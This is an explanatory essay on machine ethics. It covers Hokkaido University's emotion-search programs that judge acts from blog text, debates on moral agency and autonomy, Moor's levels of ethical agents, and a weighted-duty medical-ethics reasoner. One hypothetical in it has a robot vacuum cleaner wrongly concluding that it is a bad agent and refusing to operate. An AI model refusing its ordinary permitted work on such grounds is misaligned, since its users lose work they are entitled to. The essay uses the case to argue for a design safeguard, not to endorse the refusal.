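# Emotion-detecting AI agents, simulated ethics and moral agency

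## What it means to simulate ethics and what it means to be a moral agent

An emotion search agent is a program that looks up an act in a large collection of text, counts the emotion words that appear near it, and turns the counts into a verdict such as "good" or "bad". Researchers at Hokkaido University in Japan proposed the idea in 2005 and later built the best-documented examples. Their work belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how machines could act in morally acceptable ways. Two of them, Rzepka and Araki (2014), report agreement with human judges in 77.8% of cases in *Experience of Crowds as a Guarantee for Safe Artificial Self*. Agreement this high raises the question of whether such a program is ethical or only imitates ethics, and the answer depends a good deal on what those words mean.

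Komuda, Ptaszynski and colleagues (2010), in *Machine Moral Development*, ran their program on the phrase "stealing money". The program collected snippets of Japanese web text containing phrases that mean roughly "because of stealing money", and compared them with an emotion lexicon, a list of words and phrases sorted by the emotion they express. It found nine emotion words, including three for anger, two for sadness and one for fear. (These counts follow the paper's appendix; the last step of its worked example swaps the counts for anger and sadness.) The program also used a second list, of words for social consequences, and found matches for penalties and reprimands.

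The 2010 paper stops at this ranking. *Aristotelian Approach and Shallow Search Settings for Fast Ethical Judgment* (Komuda, Rzepka and Araki, 2013) gives a rule for turning a ranking into a verdict. The program takes the one or two most common categories if they cover more than half of the matches, and outputs "bad" if the negative ones dominate. Anger and sadness cover five of the nine words and both are negative, so the rule gives "bad", which is the right answer.

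### Simulating, inferring and acting

The most modest description is that the program simulated ethical behaviour, that is, it produced the output an ethical person would produce, whatever went on inside it. Its makers claim roughly this much. Rzepka and Araki want a system that can "simulate average ethical intuitions", and they deliberately set aside the question of consciousness.

It also seems fair to use a somewhat stronger description and say that the program inferred an ethical verdict, meaning that it derived a judgement of right or wrong from data or rules. The program calculated the answer "bad" for the phrase "stealing money" from the counts, rather than looking up an answer someone had stored.

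A much stronger claim would be that the program acted as a moral agent, meaning that it did something right or wrong for which others could hold it accountable. The case provides no support for this claim, because the program neither took money nor stopped anyone from taking it.

Each of these can happen without the others. A cash machine pays out exactly the sum requested, as an honest bank clerk would, but its software never derives a judgement about honesty, so simulation can occur without inference. Inference can also fail to match what an ethical person would say. For "deceiving somebody", Komuda and colleagues found 37 emotion words, of which 12 expressed joy and 10 fear, and the most common social consequence was forgiveness. Under the 2013 rule, joy and fear cancel out and the verdict is "ambiguous", which is a poor judgement of deceit in general.

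The Hokkaido group planned as its first product a system that would make inferences without being a moral agent. Komuda and colleagues distinguish this artificial moral adviser from an artificial moral agent. The adviser would work out what the data suggest and invite the user to think again, but it would not claim the right to judge the act good or wrong, and it would leave any action to the user.

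In people, moral agency does not depend on behaving well or on working out a verdict before acting. Someone who robs a pensioner is a moral agent, even though they are not simulating ethics while they do it. Someone who pulls a child out of the road has usually not inferred anything beforehand. We therefore cannot establish that a machine is a moral agent from its good outputs alone, or rule it out because of its bad ones.

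The literature uses the term "moral agency" loosely. A glossary entry titled *artificial moral agents* uses "weak moral agency" for systems that meet ethical criteria by following their design, without understanding. Such systems simulate ethics, sometimes with inference added, and calling this "agency" makes the gap between simulation and real moral agency look smaller than it may be.

### Moral agents and moral patients

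A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can hold accountable for it. This definition rightly leaves open what inner properties such a being needs, because the dispute over machines is about that question. Other definitions are more demanding. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems, quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent as one that can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the standard cases. Himma also holds that moral agency requires consciousness.

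In ordinary speech, holding someone to account means asking for their reasons and then blaming or excusing them. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders require less. They count an agent as accountable for an outcome if the agent is its source and the outcome can be morally assessed, as Tolmeijer and colleagues report. They reserve *responsibility* for agents that also have the right intentional states. A program with no mind could therefore be accountable in their sense, but hardly in the ordinary one.

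A moral patient is a being whom others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Infants are the clearest example. Dogs are another, since a person who kicks a dog for fun wrongs it, even though the dog does no wrong when it harms someone by biting. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) attributes this to animals largely lacking moral cognition, the ability to think in moral terms, although they have the kind of agency that goes with a basic free will. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that artificial agents might end up with a status similar to that of infants and complex animals, as beings to which people can usefully ascribe intentions but not moral responsibility.

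The reverse case, a being that can do wrong but cannot be wronged, has no agreed example. A machine that acted well or badly but felt nothing might be the first. Whether one thinks this possible depends on whether one thinks moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. If sentience is necessary for moral agency and sufficient for being a moral patient, then every moral agent is also a moral patient. If moral agency does not require sentience, a machine could be a moral agent without being a moral patient, whereas adult humans are both.

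### Three senses of autonomy

"Autonomous" causes more confusion in this debate than any other word, because engineers and philosophers use it for different things.

*Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes autonomy in the engineering sense as functioning without intervention by an outsider, and notes that systems have it in different degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner has it because it crosses a room without anyone steering it. This kind of autonomy has little bearing on ethics, since tornadoes also move without human help, as Véliz (2021) points out in *Moral zombies*.

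Autonomy can also mean governing oneself by one's own goals. The vacuum cleaner lacks this kind of autonomy because its manufacturer chose the goal of a clean floor and the machine cannot question it. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of agency that having one's own goals might involve. Intentional agency is the capacity to set and pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. Reflective agency adds the ability to endorse those beliefs, desires and intentions on reflection, and rational agency adds the ability to assess them rationally. A cat stalking a bird plausibly has intentional agency but little reflective or rational agency.

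The most demanding sense of autonomy is binding oneself by moral reasons. It goes back to Immanuel Kant, for whom an autonomous person needs no outside authority to dictate the demands of morality, and it fits the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law". Véliz considers eight meanings of autonomy collected by the philosopher Nomy Arpaly and rejects six as tests of moral agency. She keeps self-governance and reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to change one's conduct accordingly. She gives the example of a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She argues that the person's struggle is "an instruction" to the robot and not a reason, because the robot does not want to relieve anyone's aching arms or know what they feel like.

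The cat has no autonomy in this last sense, and nobody blames it for the bird. An embezzler has it because, besides pursuing his own goals, he could have recognised that the money belonged to other people and let that stop him. This capacity makes it appropriate to blame him, even though he did not use it.

Once someone has typed in a phrase, the "stealing money" program has autonomy in the engineering sense, but its goal came from its makers. Moral reasons, such as the wrongness of theft, enter its calculation only through the labels that people attached to words. If the labels on its word lists were swapped, so that anger and sadness counted as positive and joy as negative, the program would output "good" for theft, and nothing in it would counteract the change.

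An *autonomous moral agent* is a moral agent whose moral judgements and acts are its own and not only its designers' or its data's. This is a strong claim to make about a machine, and writers often use the phrase without meaning all of it. Tolmeijer and colleagues dropped it from their survey because "agent" is open to dispute and the meaning of "autonomous" varied between systems; they write "ethical machine" instead. The Hokkaido builders, Rzepka and Araki (2015), also use a more modest term in *Toward Artificial Ethical Learners*. They call their program an "Automatic Moral Agent", where "automatic" means only that it runs by itself.

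### Moor's four levels

Many cases fall between a wristwatch and a human being, and most writers on machine ethics sort them using a scale by the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) distinguishes the following kinds of agent.

*Ethical-impact agents* have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is Qatar's robotic camel jockeys, which reduce the need to exploit children as riders, although nothing in the robots' workings has to do with children.

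*Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, checks that the money is there, and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor calls this a built-in virtue, which comes from hardware or programming rather than from habit, as it would in a person.

*Explicit ethical agents* represent ethical considerations and reason with them. Moor expects them to handle a variety of situations, find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict, and act *from* ethics, whereas an implicit agent merely acts in accordance with it. In 2009 he thought sophisticated machines of this kind existed only in fiction. Tolmeijer and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which covers machines whose programming or reasoning contains normative premises that they use in deciding. A real robot, described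 in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, meets this definition. It estimates the consequences of actions with an internal simulation, which its builders call a consequence engine. They describe its ethics as consequentialist, meaning that whether an action is right depends on its outcomes.

*Full ethical agents* also make ethical judgements and can often justify them, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (having thoughts that are about something) as well. Moor's prime example is normal adult humans. He doubts that robots will become full ethical agents in the foreseeable future, if ever, and recommends that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents without waiting to find out.

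Komuda and colleagues present their emotion search agent as a first step toward an explicit moral agent. By the lower standard, one could argue that it already is one, treating the positive and negative labels on its word lists as its normative premises. It does not meet Moor's own description, which involves resolving conflicts between principles, because it has no principles that could conflict.

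Tolmeijer and colleagues criticize Moor's scale because he never defines a moral agent, which leaves room to doubt whether something like an autopilot is an agent at all. Véliz denies that there is any gap between the explicit and full levels because, in her view, only something sentient could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If she is right, the explicit agents that Moor recommends as a target are as far off as the full agents he advises researchers to leave alone.

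### What kind of search this is

In much of artificial intelligence, a "search algorithm" explores possible moves or plans, as a chess program does when it compares lines of play. In an emotion search agent, the term means retrieving text. The program that Rzepka and Araki describe sends variants of a phrase to a search engine, which returns snippets of Japanese blogs containing exactly those words. The program then scans the snippets for entries in its lexicons. Unlike a chess program, it therefore cannot be credited with comparing possible actions. Given "stealing money", it reports on what bloggers have already written, without examining alternatives such as borrowing the money or going without.

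### Two questions

"Can a machine be ethical?" therefore covers two questions, and people who argue about it often answer different ones. One is whether systems of this kind can produce ethical behaviour, which evidence can settle, at least for a given range of situations. Moor proposes comparing a machine's decisions with those of humans or asking it for justifications, and prefers justifications because humans often disagree about the decisions. The 77.8% agreement is relevant only to this question.

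The other question is whether producing ethical behaviour makes a system a moral agent. A higher score would not answer it, because the disagreement is about what moral agency requires. There are three competing views. Véliz argues that a being without sentience cannot value anything or act for moral reasons, so a machine that feels nothing can at most imitate morality. The second view is that functioning as a moral agent is enough. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) summarises the position of Floridi and Sanders, who hold that a digital system can be a moral agent without being responsible for what it does. The third view emphasises autonomy and moral reasons more than feeling. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) conclude that current systems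 are not autonomous enough, because they work within objectives that someone else has programmed.

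## How a search for emotion words becomes a moral verdict

The Hokkaido programs rest on the assumption that conscience is largely an estimate of what others would think. Komuda and colleagues support it with a line they credit to the seventeenth-century theologian Jeremy Taylor, that conscience is "in most men, an anticipation of the opinions of others". They also cite psychologists who found that children acquire a conscience by learning emotional patterns from other people. If this is how conscience works, a program might approximate one by collecting the emotions that people express about an act. The web is a convenient source because people describe their lives there unprompted.

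Taylor's line only describes how conscience works in most people. It leaves open whether the opinions they anticipate are right, but a program that outputs "good" and "bad" needs those opinions to be right most of the time. Rzepka and Araki (2005) made the original proposal in *What Statistics Could Do for Ethics?*, and in 2014 they stated the assumption behind it, that most people express ethically correct opinions about the behaviour of others. Rzepka, Masui and Araki (2009), in *The First Challenge to Discover Morality Level In Text Utterances*, also state this assumption openly, aiming to simulate common ethical behaviour "without analyzing why the majority react correctly". No comparison with human raters can test the assumption, since the raters' own opinions could be wrong in the same way.

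### From a phrase to a ranking

When someone enters *kuruma-wo nusumu*, "to steal a car", the program first uses a standard tool for analysing Japanese to split the phrase into a noun, a particle that marks the object, and a verb. It then rewrites the verb with endings that mean roughly "because", "since" or "if", producing *nusumu-to*, *nusumu-node*, *nusumu-kara*, *nusun-de* and *nusun-dara*.

These endings make the search more likely to find an act's consequences. A search for the bare phrase would return any sentence that mentions stealing a car, whereas a sentence containing "because he stole a car" probably goes on to say what happened as a result. In Japanese the consequence normally follows the verb, so the program can look for it to the right of the phrase. Rzepka, Matsumoto and Araki tested whether the side matters in *Praiseworthy Act Recognition Using Web-based Knowledge and Semantic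 Categories* (2016). On one set of acts, a version of the program that read only the text to the right was correct in 83.3% of cases, against 66.7% when it read only the text to the left.

The system sends each rewritten phrase to a search engine as an exact query. The early versions used Yahoo Japan, and Komuda, Rzepka and Araki (2013) fetched 500 snippets for each of the five endings. Because Yahoo allowed only 5,000 searches a day, the group moved to a stored collection of posts from the Japanese blog service Ameba, which they could search as often as they liked.

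The program then scans the snippets for entries in two lists. One, an emotion lexicon, comes from Akira Nakamura's *Dictionary of Emotive Expressions*, which he compiled from Japanese literature over several decades. Nakamura sorted the entries into ten classes: joy, fondness, relief, anger, gloom, fear, shame, dislike, excitement and surprise. They include single words such as *ureshii* (happy) and idioms such as *mushizu ga hashiru* (to have the creeps). Of the 2,100 entries that Komuda and colleagues used in 2010, 532 expressed dislike and only 65 expressed shame.

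The second list is the consequence lexicon, which the group compiled itself. It has 134 entries in five pairs: praise and reprimands, awards and penalties, society's approval and disapproval, legal and illegal, forgivable and unforgivable. Most of the words came from thesauruses, and the penalties include terms for fines and imprisonment.

Finally, the program adds up the matches in each class and ranks the classes. Sometimes the result is clear. For "son marrying someone", joy and fondness made up 96 of 99 emotion words. For "has killed mother", the leading classes were dislike, anger and shock. Other rankings are hard to interpret. The 40 emotion words for "to fire somebody" included seven for fear, six each for joy and excitement, five for relief and four for anger. This may fairly reflect how people feel about dismissals, but it gives little guidance on whether to fire someone.

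### What the method takes from Kohlberg and Bentham

The consequence lexicon follows psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. Young children think about avoiding punishment, then about what they can gain. Later, people think about others' approval, then law and order, then the social contract, and finally universal principles. The lexicon covers the earlier stages with words for penalties, awards, approval and legality. It has no category for universal principles, so a sentence calling an act unfair would add nothing to the count unless it also contained a word from one of the existing categories.

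Kohlberg was describing the reasons people give for their moral judgments, but the program treats those reasons as evidence. Komuda and colleagues illustrate why the first stage is a poor guide with the example of a boy whose parents ground him for a week for spoiling his dinner with sweets, but for only a day for killing his hamster. He concludes that eating the sweets was worse. A program that counts words for punishment can make the same mistake. In Komuda and colleagues' results, a penalty was the leading social consequence of both "eating beef" and "having sex".

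The other borrowing is from Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, who thought the rightness of an act depends on the pleasure and pain it produces. His "felicific calculus" lists seven things to measure: how intense the pleasure is, how long it lasts, how certain it is, how soon it comes, how likely it is to lead to more pleasure, how unlikely it is to lead to pain, and how many people it affects.

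In the 2013 paper *Possible Usage of Sentiment Analysis for Calculating Vectors of Felific Calculus*, Rzepka and Araki proposed estimating all seven of the calculus's variables from text. For intensity, the program adds half a point to a match preceded by a word like "very" and subtracts half a point for "a bit". It adjusts similarly for certainty, using words such as "probably". For duration, it converts expressions of time into days, so being busy "for whole year" becomes 365.2425 and rain from morning till evening becomes 0.4582. The researchers had word lists for how soon a consequence comes but did not use them because they had not agreed on how this should affect the score. They planned to count the people affected but had not yet done so.

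In 2015 Rzepka and Araki said they were still working on the calculus. The 2013 decision rule does not need it, because the rule is based on the number of matches in each class and gives mild annoyance the same weight as intense rage.

Even a finished version of the program would differ from Bentham's calculus, which considers the feelings an act causes in everyone it affects. The program counts the feelings that people write about after mentioning the act, and the writer might be the thief, the victim, a neighbour or someone reviewing a film. Some of the people affected, such as murder victims, can't write about the act at all.

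### A verdict worked through

Komuda and colleagues found 97 matches for "someone has killed a man". Of these, 32 expressed fear, 16 excitement and 15 sadness. They published the ranking without a verdict, and the rule for producing one did not appear until 2013. Applying that rule to the 2010 counts is therefore a reconstruction, not a result the group reported. It also covers only the emotional half of the method, because the 2010 results include no social consequences for this phrase.

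Under that rule, the top one or two categories determine the result if they have more than half of the matches. The program outputs "good" if at least two-thirds of the result is positive, "bad" if at least two-thirds is negative, and "ambiguous" otherwise. It treats a search with fewer than three matches as a failure.

Fear has 33% of the matches, which is too few to decide alone. Fear and excitement together have 48 of 97, or 49.5%, and just miss the threshold. Komuda and colleagues do not say what happens in this case, but since their rule starts from the top three categories, it seems natural to keep all three. They account for 63 matches. (One could also read the text as comparing the top category with the top three only. Fear would then have 32 of 63, just over half, and the verdict would be "bad" at once.)

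Fear and sadness are negative, but excitement is harder to classify because people get excited at both weddings and riots. The 2013 description of the rule leaves out how the program classifies excitement. In 2016 Rzepka and colleagues excluded excitement and surprise because they considered neither distinctly positive or negative.

The two-thirds threshold is also unclear. In their text, Komuda and colleagues require two-thirds of "the results" to be negative, which could mean matches or categories. Their flowchart requires *more than* two-thirds of the top categories to be negative. If two of three top categories are negative, the share is exactly two-thirds, which could pass the test in the text but fails the one in the flowchart.

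| How excitement counts | Two-thirds of matches | Two-thirds of categories | More than two-thirds of categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Bad (63 of 63) | Bad (3 of 3) | Bad (3 of 3) |
| Positive or neutral | Bad (47 of 63) | Bad (2 of 3) | Ambiguous (2 of 3) |
| Left out | Bad (47 of 47) | Bad (2 of 2) | Bad (2 of 2) |

Most readings give "bad", which is the right answer. The exception is the flowchart taken literally, with excitement counted but not as negative.

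However, the result is less secure than it looks in the table. Suppose the search had found two more words for excitement in a blog. Fear and excitement would then have 50 of 99 matches, just over half, and sadness would drop out. If excitement is not negative, only one of the two remaining categories is negative, and it has only 64% of their matches. The verdict on killing a man would then be "ambiguous" on every version of the two-thirds rule.

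### Tests against human raters

The 2010 experiment ran 100 phrases through the program without asking anyone else to judge them. Rzepka and Araki (2012) collected human ratings for comparison in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*. They asked seven Japanese people in their twenties, six of them men, to rate 72 acts from -5 (most unethical) to +5 (most ethical). An average below -2.5 counted as bad, one above +2.5 as good, and the rest as ambiguous. The acts came from applied ethics textbooks, with less controversial related acts added, such as "eating a cow" alongside "killing a cow". Rzepka and Araki had expected most acts to depend on context, but only 30.5% were rated ambiguous.

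The program was correct in 55.1% of cases when it used the web search engine. When it used the blog collection, it was correct in 77% of cases with a short emotion lexicon, 70.3% with the consequence lexicon and 40.7% with the full emotion lexicon.

The longer word list did much worse because many of its expressions, which Nakamura collected from literature, are archaic and produced misleading matches in modern blogs. The short version kept only 145 frequent expressions out of 1,677. The crowd's opinions were the same in both runs, so the difference between 40.7% and 77% comes entirely from which words the researchers chose to count.

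I would not read too much into the 77%, which is probably the source of the 77.8% agreement that the group reported in 2014.

The web search found an answer for 72% of the acts and the blog search for far fewer, and the score seems to cover only the acts with an answer. Rzepka and Araki also compared several settings on the same acts, so the best result probably overstates the method's performance a little. They do not report how well a program would score by always answering "bad", which matters because the list includes clearly bad acts such as kidnapping a child and causing a war.

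In 2013 Komuda and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine raters and 69 acts. The blog version had an f-score of 0.520 and the web version 0.502, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The f-score combines precision (the share of the program's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of cases it finds). Recall was the weak point. The researchers were willing to accept this in a program that talks to people, because they thought it more natural for the program to ignore an immoral remark than to misjudge one.

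The 2015 version aimed to reduce the worst mistakes, in which the program output "good" for an act that people considered bad, or the reverse. Rzepka and Araki used 15 verb endings, counted only words after the verb, and skipped negated words. They gave one point when the program and people agreed, half a point when only one verdict was "ambiguous", and nothing for opposite verdicts. On 68 acts from the earlier study, opposite verdicts fell from 6 to 2, but the f-score also fell, from 0.467 to 0.445.

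For an adviser, this looks like a good trade, because telling a child that bullying is fine does more damage than telling them it depends. The numbers are small, though, and while the changes fixed all six of the old opposite verdicts, they introduced two new ones. Rzepka and Araki also expanded the list to 207 acts, but two students wrote the additions and rated each other's, so each new act had only one rater. Some of the additions were rather strange, such as "eating a car".

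The highest figure, 94% agreement, comes from the 2016 study by Rzepka and colleagues. The task was different, and probably easier, because the program had to decide whether an act deserved praise, with no "ambiguous" option. Three judges had written the 64 acts as examples of things worth praising or not, such as passing an exam or failing to keep a promise. The program found matches for 50 of the acts and got 47 right, which is 94% of the matched acts but 73% of the full list.

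A further problem with the 94% is that the researchers describe no test on a separate set of acts. The program had reached 90.9% with the emotion and consequence lexicons together, and it improved when the researchers gave extra weight to words from certain semantic categories. They found these categories in sentences about acts that the judges had already labelled, then chose the weights that scored best. Some of the categories also look like accidents of the data, since "Birds" and "Respecting / Thanking / Trusting" both came out as typical of acts that do not deserve praise.

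### Where the verdicts go wrong

One of the two new errors in 2015 was "preventing conception", where the program's verdict was the opposite of the raters'. Rzepka and Araki read the posts and found that most of the bloggers were writing about their pets and how the animals had reacted. The phrase matched and the emotions were real, but the raters had presumably been thinking about people.

The other was "preventing a war". The search found few examples, and in one of them the writer said that telling our children that war is a misery and a tragedy is not enough to prevent wars. "Misery" and "tragedy" are negative words, and they tipped the verdict to "bad". Part of the problem was that the Japanese ending used in the example can also express a purpose. The program treated a description of what it takes to prevent a war as a description of what happens if you do.

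In the 2010 experiment, "Killing 3 people" produced only five emotion words, including two for anger and one for joy. Komuda and colleagues suggest that the joy might have come from a video game review, where shooting three enemies is better than shooting two. Under the 2013 rule, the verdict would depend only on anger and joy. Two of their three matches are negative, so whether the verdict is "bad" or "ambiguous" would again depend on whether exactly two-thirds is enough.

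In all of these cases the program found emotion words near the phrase, but the emotions were about something other than the act it was judging. More text helps with some of these errors, since a few misleading sentences matter less among thousands. It does not help when the misleading sentences are typical, as with the pets, or when people write about a subject without using any of the listed words, as with "killing a president", where none of the sentences found contained one.

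The obvious remedy is to work out who did what to whom in each sentence, but in 2013 Komuda and colleagues found that deeper analysis took minutes and sometimes hours, too long for a conversation. They tried a shortcut, ignoring any sentence that contained a negation, but it made the results worse.

A program can reach correct verdicts in the same way it makes errors. "Misery" and "tragedy" would have given the right answer for "causing a war", and nobody checking only the verdict would have noticed a problem. This is one reason why a high score against human raters is weak evidence that a program responds to what makes an act wrong.

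### The objection to imitating the crowd

All of these errors come from misreading the crowd, but the crowd may also not deserve to be imitated. Pontier and Hoorn, whose own program weighs medical duties against each other, make this more basic objection to the 2005 proposal in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do* (2012). They grant that the method could be useful for imitating human ethical behaviour. But they think it implausible that such a machine could behave better than humans, because it bases its decisions on people's average behaviour, "misbehavior included".

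The program collects people's reactions to acts, and people often disapprove of things they do themselves, so the objection as stated is not quite accurate. Someone who cheats on his taxes may still be angry when his neighbour does it. Rzepka and Araki rely on this difference when they write that most people are usually right when judging others, even if they are wrong about why.

There is also a reasonable argument that a crowd can judge better than its typical member. If each person's judgement is slightly off in a different direction, the errors tend to cancel out in the average. This is the "wisdom of crowds" invoked in the Hokkaido papers. Averaging might make a program less erratic than most individuals, and perhaps fairer, since a program has no personal ties that could lead to favouritism.

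But averaging cancels out errors only if people make different ones. If most people share a prejudice, averaging preserves it, and the program would report it with more confidence than any one person might have. I think Pontier and Hoorn's objection is sound only in this form.

The 2010 results for "killing a criminal" may be an example. The leading emotions were joy and excitement, with eight words each out of 39, followed by fear with seven.

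Rzepka and Araki themselves ask whether the majority is correct, noting that Osama bin Laden was a hero to some groups while others wanted him dead. They also doubt that anonymous Japanese bloggers represent the whole of society. In 2014 they planned modules that would compare the crowd's opinions with trustworthy texts, such as highly cited research papers, and with what people write in other languages. In 2015 they added legal documents to the list and called the whole arrangement a "doubt mechanism". Both papers present these checks as future work.

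The checks would help to different degrees. Scientific papers can correct false beliefs about consequences. If bloggers fear a vaccine because they think it causes an illness, research can show that it does not. Research is much less able to settle whether it is wrong to eat pigs. Checking the law can reveal cases where a crowd enjoys something that the courts punish, but laws have permitted slavery, so agreement with the law is weak evidence that the crowd is right. Comparing languages can expose a local prejudice, but when two cultures disagree, the program still needs a way to decide which to follow.

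A program that overrules the crowd whenever the law or a scientific journal contradicts it needs a rule about which source takes priority, and somebody has to write that rule. This is a difficulty for the whole project, because one of its attractions, according to Rzepka and Araki, is that it "does not require programming of any moral rule". The builders could reasonably reply that one such rule is far less than a full moral code, but it would still be a moral choice made by programmers, which they hoped to avoid.

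### What the builders claim

Rzepka and Araki are more cautious in their claims about the program's nature than in their hopes for its verdicts. They set aside the question of consciousness, saying they follow Alan Turing in avoiding unproductive debates until someone has created a moral reasoner indistinguishable from a human. This postpones the question of whether such a reasoner would be a moral agent.

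They think an artificial ethical decision maker would need a self, but an adviser would not, just as IBM's Watson needed none to beat people at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Suppose, for example, that the owners of a robot vacuum cleaner jokingly tell it that dust is called "people" and that the robot is killing them. If the robot learned who it was from such remarks, it might conclude that it was a bad agent and refuse to operate. They therefore want manufacturers to build some basic facts into the robot, starting with the fact that it is a vacuum cleaner.

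A "self" of this kind is a stored description, far from what philosophers usually mean by the word. The 2009 paper offers a different idea in reply to the philosopher Christopher Grau, who had argued that it is rather difficult for a robot to be ethical without a self and free will. Rzepka and colleagues say that using real people's experiences avoids the lack of an "I" in the machine, "because it becomes 'most of us'". This seems to concede part of Grau's point, because if the program's judgements belong to most of us, it is hard to see how they could also be its own.

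In 2013, Komuda and colleagues set out the group's plan to reach an artificial moral agent in stages: adviser, conscience and agent. The adviser, the first stage, only invites the user to think again. They compare it to the part of human conscience that operates before an act.

Human conscience also operates after an act, when people feel content or remorse. The second stage would imitate this by having the program use the same search for emotion words to examine how the people involved reacted, then mark the act as a success or a failure. A companion robot that told a joke at a funeral would detect the distress around it and record a failure. Like a remorseful person, it would have the information that it had upset people, but nothing in the design requires it to feel bad.

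The third stage is the agent, which, unlike the adviser, would claim the right to judge acts as good or wrong. The plan gives much less detail about what would entitle it to do so. The first two stages add information about what people generally feel and then about what these particular people felt. Moving from adviser to agent changes the program's standing, and it is not obvious that any amount of further information about other people's emotions would bring about that change.

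## Ethical reasoners and language models that do more than search

The Hokkaido programs contain no moral principles, so they have no other basis for a judgement when the crowd is wrong or when a search returns posts about pets. Other researchers have written principles into a program, learned them from experts, or trained a language model on so many judgements that it can handle cases nobody has judged before. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a common division of such systems into top-down ones that start from an ethical theory, bottom-up ones that learn from examples, and hybrids that do both.

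Pontier and Hoorn objected that an emotion search agent, which is bottom-up, copies human misbehaviour. They built a medical-ethics reasoner whose moral content is mostly top-down.

### Three duties and their weights

The reasoner deals with one kind of problem, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health care worker has to decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both options against three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and beneficence (doing good). Autonomy has a weight of 1, non-maleficence 0.74 and beneficence 0.52.

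The order follows what Pontier and Hoorn take to be a consensus in medical ethics, that a health care worker should challenge a patient's refusal only if the patient is not fully autonomous and refusing would either cause harm or mean losing a large benefit. For each option, someone enters how far it serves or violates each duty, on a scale from -1 to 1. The program multiplies each number by that duty's weight and adds up the results.

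Suppose a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. He has an irrational fear of medication, perhaps because a relative died shortly after taking some. Trying again to persuade him goes somewhat against his autonomy (-0.5), but it fully serves the other two duties (1 each). Its score is -0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0.74 + 1 × 0.52 = 0.76. Accepting the refusal has the opposite effects and scores -0.76, so the program recommends trying again. This agrees with the ethicists Buchanan and Brock, whose 1989 book supplied the correct answers.

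Now suppose he refuses the same antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Buchanan and Brock think the worker must accept this, since the decision is fully the patient's own. In the program, accepting now fully serves autonomy (1 instead of 0.5), which raises that option's score to -0.26. This is still far below 0.76, so the weights give the wrong answer. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives two extra points to any option that fully respects autonomy.

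The table shows all six of their test cases, with scores recalculated from the weights. (The published scores differ by up to 0.04.)

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, irrational fear | 0.76 | -0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | 0.76 | -0.26, or 1.74 with the extra rule | Accept |
| Antibiotic against mild complications, religious belief | 0.13 | 0.37, or 2.37 with the extra rule | Accept |
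| Relief from symptoms of a virus, false rumours | -0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy for a few more months, denial of the cancer | 0.13 | -0.13 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a facial growth, probable depression | 0.02 | -0.02 | Try again |

The program would have needed the extra rule even with better weights. Autonomy's weight can stay at 1, with *s* as the sum of the other two weights. In the second case, accepting scores 1 - *s* and trying again scores *s* - 0.5, so the program accepts only if *s* is below 0.75. In the chemotherapy case, trying again scores 0.5*s* - 0.5 and accepting scores 0.5 - 0.5*s*, so the program tries again only if *s* is above 1. No value of *s* satisfies both conditions. The experts seem to treat a fully autonomous refusal as a veto, regardless of the harm.

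With the rule, the program agrees with the experts in all six cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Pontier and Hoorn added the rule to fit one of the cases and report no test on others. They also took the numbers for each option from Buchanan and Brock, the experts whose verdicts they were trying to match. Before the program starts, a person has to answer the difficult question of whether a refusal is fully autonomous.

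Pontier and Hoorn acknowledge that the religious patient might be under pressure from a religious leader, in which case his refusal would not be fully autonomous. They also point out that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would have the same numbers as his refusal of the antibiotic, so the program would approve the request, although many countries forbid euthanasia.

They also suspect that most laypeople would question a refusal of life-saving medicine, whatever the reason. If so, a program that imitated laypeople and one that imitated ethicists would give different answers about this patient, and each would be right by its own standard.

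### Adding emotion to the calculation

Pontier and Hoorn designed the reasoner to fit an existing program called Silicon Coppélia, which models emotional decision making. Silicon Coppélia estimates an action's usefulness to the agent by multiplying how far the action promotes a goal by how much the agent wants that goal. The reasoner calculates its moral score the same way, with duties as the goals, so the two scores are easy to combine.

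The combined system was still a plan in 2012. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues describe it in *Moral Coppélia*. It rates each action by a weighted sum of the action's moral score, its usefulness to the agent, and how close it is likely to bring the agent to the emotions the agent wants. For example, if an agent wants excitement and holds that shoplifting leads to excitement at a level of 0.6, shoplifting becomes more attractive to it.

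Pontier and colleagues wanted to explain why people respond differently to two well-known dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one, and most people say they would divert it. In the second, you can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say they would not. A program that only adds up lives treats the two dilemmas alike. Pontier and colleagues think people respond differently because they react emotionally to someone standing close by. Their system can reproduce this difference because it weighs emotion separately.

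This makes the program more like a person, but not necessarily more ethical. The emotional term corrects a mistake in the arithmetic if pushing the stranger is wrong but introduces one if it is right, and the program cannot determine which is the case.

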